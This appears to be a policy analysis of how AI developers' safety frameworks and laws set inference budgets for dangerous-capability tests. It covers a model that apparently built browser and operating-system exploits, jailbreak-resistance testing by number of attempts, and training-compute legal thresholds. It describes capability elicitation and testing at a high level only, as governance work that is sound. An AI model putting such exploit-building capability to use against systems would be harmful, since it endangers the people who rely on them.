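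OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more about spending than the framework requires. Some of the strongest evidence came from long runs in which experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or direction. Astra could use the web and delegate work to up to 64 subagents. It built a working exploit for a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit. In a separate test, it broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

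OpenAI gives no token count or price for these runs, but a rough guess is possible from AISI's results. Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, or about $10 an hour. At that rate, 41 hours on the browser would cost about $410 for one agent and $26,000 for 64 agents working the whole time. The true cost could fall outside this range, because OpenAI used a very high reasoning setting and AISI's runs may themselves have involved several agents. Even several times $26,000 would be well within the $1 million that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't work out the cost per success.

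The benchmark results vary in how much they reveal about the budget:

- ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A flaw earns full credit if any of five attempts ends in the model running its own code. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, so more spending couldn't have raised the score. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training.
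- On ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, OpenAI plotted success against output tokens, which amounts to a capability curve. It set no time limit but did cap the tokens, and its description omits the size of the cap.
- SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI allowed four attempts and added up the tokens from all of them. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, with Astra using about a quarter as many output tokens.

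A cap on total spending requires the SRE-Bench method, because it counts the cost of retries. In its contribution to the card, Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Astra's tokens turned out to cost about twice as much, so the real figure is nearer two-thirds.

### When the test finds no danger

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and lists "longer rollouts" among the things that could reveal more capability. This doesn't weaken the Critical designation, since Astra had already crossed that threshold. It matters more for OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Several of the tests behind that conclusion had tight limits.

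In one of them, an agent had five hours to improve a small open model using a single H100, a data-centre chip; the full version of the benchmark allows ten. In another, a revised set of 72 machine-learning competitions, OpenAI produced strong reference solutions with a scaffold that uses extra test-time compute, then ranked solutions produced without the scaffold against those references. So OpenAI had a way to use more compute on these tasks, but the extra compute didn't count towards Astra's score.

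These limits might not have changed the verdict. The High level is defined by the model's effect on the whole company, which OpenAI compares to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra scored 78%, below the warning score, on a test of 41 real research bugs that had taken OpenAI's staff hours or days to fix. But OpenAI can use far more than five hours of one chip's time on a research project, so the tests provide little evidence of what Astra could do at the budget that matters for this threshold.

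In its biology tests for the High level, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the warning score of 80%. OpenAI makes no comparable adjustment for what a larger inference budget might have added to the score.

The card does treat budgets explicitly in its safeguard tests. OpenAI reports how well Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, as the attacker gets more attempts. Astra passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*. A dangerous-capability threshold could use the same format, with the budget in dollars instead of attempts.

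### Google's comparison with human teams

Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that the newest version of Google's framework was still 3.1, from April. That version has "critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

Google's critical level "ML R&D automation level 1" is the rule that comes closest to requiring that a model cost about the same as the people who do the work now. A model reaches this level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Google recommends protecting such a model's weights at the second-highest of RAND's five security levels.

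Suppose a research team costs $5 million a year and a model could do all its work for $50 million (both figures are invented). The model would not reach the level, even though Google might pay ten times as much to get the research sooner or to get research it couldn't hire people to do. A parity rule suits an outsider choosing between a model and hired help better than it suits a developer that may value speed more than savings.

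The wording leaves other questions open. "All-inclusive" presumably covers experiments as well as inference, which matters because experiments made up most of the cost in METR's NanoGPT runs. Google doesn't explain how close "approximately comparable" has to be. "Any team" most naturally means every team, in which case a model that could replace nine out of ten teams would still be below the level.

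A second critical level, for acceleration, does not use the cost comparison. A model reaches it once it "has been used" to make AI development substantially faster than past rates, so the relevant budget is whatever Google actually spent. But Google can confirm the acceleration only after it has begun.

Google's approach to testing depends on who is likely to try hardest to draw out a model's abilities. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than it puts into testing for them, so its evaluations need to be conservative. For AI research, it expects no outsider to try much harder than Google itself, and it may rely on records of its own progress. Those records could help with the problem in OpenAI's self-improvement tests, because they come from real projects with real budgets.

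For its other tests, Google aims to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", which leaves testers to decide what is appropriate. The level for weapons of mass destruction refers to "low to medium resourced actors" without giving an amount, and the level for cyberattacks doesn't specify an actor. If "low to medium" could mean anything from RAND's $1,000 to its $1 million, the invented model's success rate in a single run could range from 10% to at least 60%.

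Google builds in a margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical level, intended to warn if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. These changes could also account for falling inference prices, but only if Google counts lower prices as progress.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the framework and assessed a new model against both kinds of level. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it had automated parts of the work with people still involved.

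### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft's framework comes closest to the projections described in the previous section. Under it, testers should extrapolate from the resources they put into elicitation to those available to the actors in each threat model. But Microsoft doesn't state how much each actor has or how to extrapolate. For the invented model, a tester could therefore choose either a curve that gives 26% and clears the model or one that gives 77% and doesn't.

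Anthropic took a similar position in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's comparison covers but Anthropic has since replaced. Testers had to use enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers, and to consider scaffolds and further training. The policy also called for a new full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. The second trigger could prompt a new assessment of a model that had become more dangerous because people had learned to use it better, even if nobody had retrained it.

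Some of Anthropic's published tests from that period allowed repeated attempts. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that on long-form virology tasks, a success in any of five attempts counted. That is a budget of five attempts, but the total inference used depends on how long each attempt runs.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Frameworks generally apply to models, but developers also sell products that run an already released model with more inference. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, is a version of Google's Gemini 3 that uses more inference on hard problems. Google released it without its own model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Critics objected that Google had released a more capable product without publishing separate safety results for it.

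Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) documented Deep Think separately, whereas the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for the next generation, assessed the safety of the standard model.

Noam Brown replied to the critics that anyone willing to pay could build something similar to Deep Think from the standard model, Gemini 3 Pro. If customers can get the same capability by running many copies of Gemini 3 Pro and combining their answers, withholding Deep Think wouldn't keep it from them. By this argument, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro at that level of spending when it released the model.

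Under Brown's reply, Google still had a duty to test, but at an earlier release. A second assessment would have added little if Google had already tested Gemini 3 Pro at budgets as high as Deep Think's. Otherwise, the critics had found a real gap in testing, which had existed since the standard model came out.

The reply is also weaker if the product includes more than extra inference. Google described the 2.5 version as combining parallel thinking with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. If the later version also had special training, customers couldn't reproduce it just by paying for more runs of the standard model. Users of a finished product also don't have to build a good scaffold themselves, so people with less skill can use the capability.

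Google published its current framework after the release, but its rules show how Google might handle a similar case. According to Rijo, Google counts versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come from the same original training run. A later version needs a new full assessment if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The framework doesn't exempt gains from inference, so a Deep Think product could meet both conditions.

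OpenAI's framework would also cover some products of this kind, because it applies to agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do and to significant new features that make an earlier safety report out of date. When OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, it added an appendix to Astra's system card instead of publishing a separate one. Including the largest budget tested matters more than where the information appears. A developer could then compare each new product with that figure and repeat the assessment if the product uses a larger budget or has had further training.

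### What public rules require

The EU's Code of Practice addresses inference more directly than most company frameworks. Signatories commit to at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and the Code lists adjusting test-time compute as one way to do this. Their elicitation must at least match what people misusing the model could realistically achieve, as well as the tools and scaffolds the model is expected to be used with.

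The Code also requires developers to give evaluators enough computing power for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats. This would rule out stopping a test at 2.5 million tokens only because the evaluators had run out of money, if a realistic attacker could continue. But the Code gives no figure for "sufficiently long", so a regulator who thought a test was too short would have to argue from the developer's own threat model.

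California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the law doesn't require them to specify an inference budget. They must follow the framework they publish or face a civil penalty. A developer that wrote "we test up to $100,000 a run" would be legally bound by a figure it didn't have to include. This makes the commitment more credible, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to replace the figure with a vague term such as "appropriate".

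The act also requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It leaves unclear whether a product that only runs an existing model with more inference compute counts as substantially modified, so a dispute like the one over Deep Think could arise under the act.

In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to these rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the California act and the EU Code. The document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the separate Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI handles the most serious risks. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, so a test budget recommended by NIST would be binding only if a law or contract adopted it.

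### Why training-compute triggers miss inference

Both sets of binding rules cover models based largely on how much computing was used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither total includes the computing customers use to run the finished model.

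Toby Ord explained the weakness of training-compute triggers in 2025. They work if more training is the main way to make a model more capable. But if users can get the same improvement by using more compute at inference, a model below the threshold can do things that lawmakers expected only from models above it. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to avoid the law.

MIRI has estimated how the two kinds of computing trade off. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute for the same performance. Suppose the invented model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts it above California's line, and needs $40,000 a run to reach a 50% success rate. A similar model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be below the line. If MIRI's estimate held for this task, the smaller model would reach 50% at

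$40,000 × 25 = $1 million

a run. An amateur couldn't pay that, but it is the full budget that RAND gives a crime syndicate. Cutting training compute by another factor of 10 would raise the price to $25 million, which only a few states could afford for one attempt. The exchange probably stops working well before then on tasks where the smaller model reaches a plateau.

Whether the exchange saves money depends on how much somebody plans to use the model. Let *T* be the cost of training the larger model and *X* the cost of all the inference it would do. The smaller model costs *T*/10 to train and 25*X* to run, so it is cheaper overall if

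*T*/10 + 25*X* < *T* + *X*

which simplifies to *X* < 0.0375*T*. With an invented training cost of $1 billion, the smaller model is cheaper only if the larger one would have needed less than $37.5 million of inference. A company with millions of customers would spend far more than that, so it has good commercial reasons to train the larger model and accept the legal duties. The smaller model makes more sense for a state that wants a few successful operations. Training-compute triggers therefore work better for mass-market developers than for an actor who plans to use a model rarely and spend heavily each time.

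Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold to catch smaller models, but each reduction would also cover more developers whose models nobody will ever run at $1 million per run. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. The Commission would still need to know what the model can do at a high inference budget, and someone would have to pay for that test.

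Adding inference to the legal total would be difficult. Before releasing a model, a developer knows how much computing it used in training, but inference happens later, often on other people's hardware, and the total grows for as long as anyone uses the model. Requiring developers to test up to a stated budget avoids this problem, because they can do it before release and an auditor can check the records.
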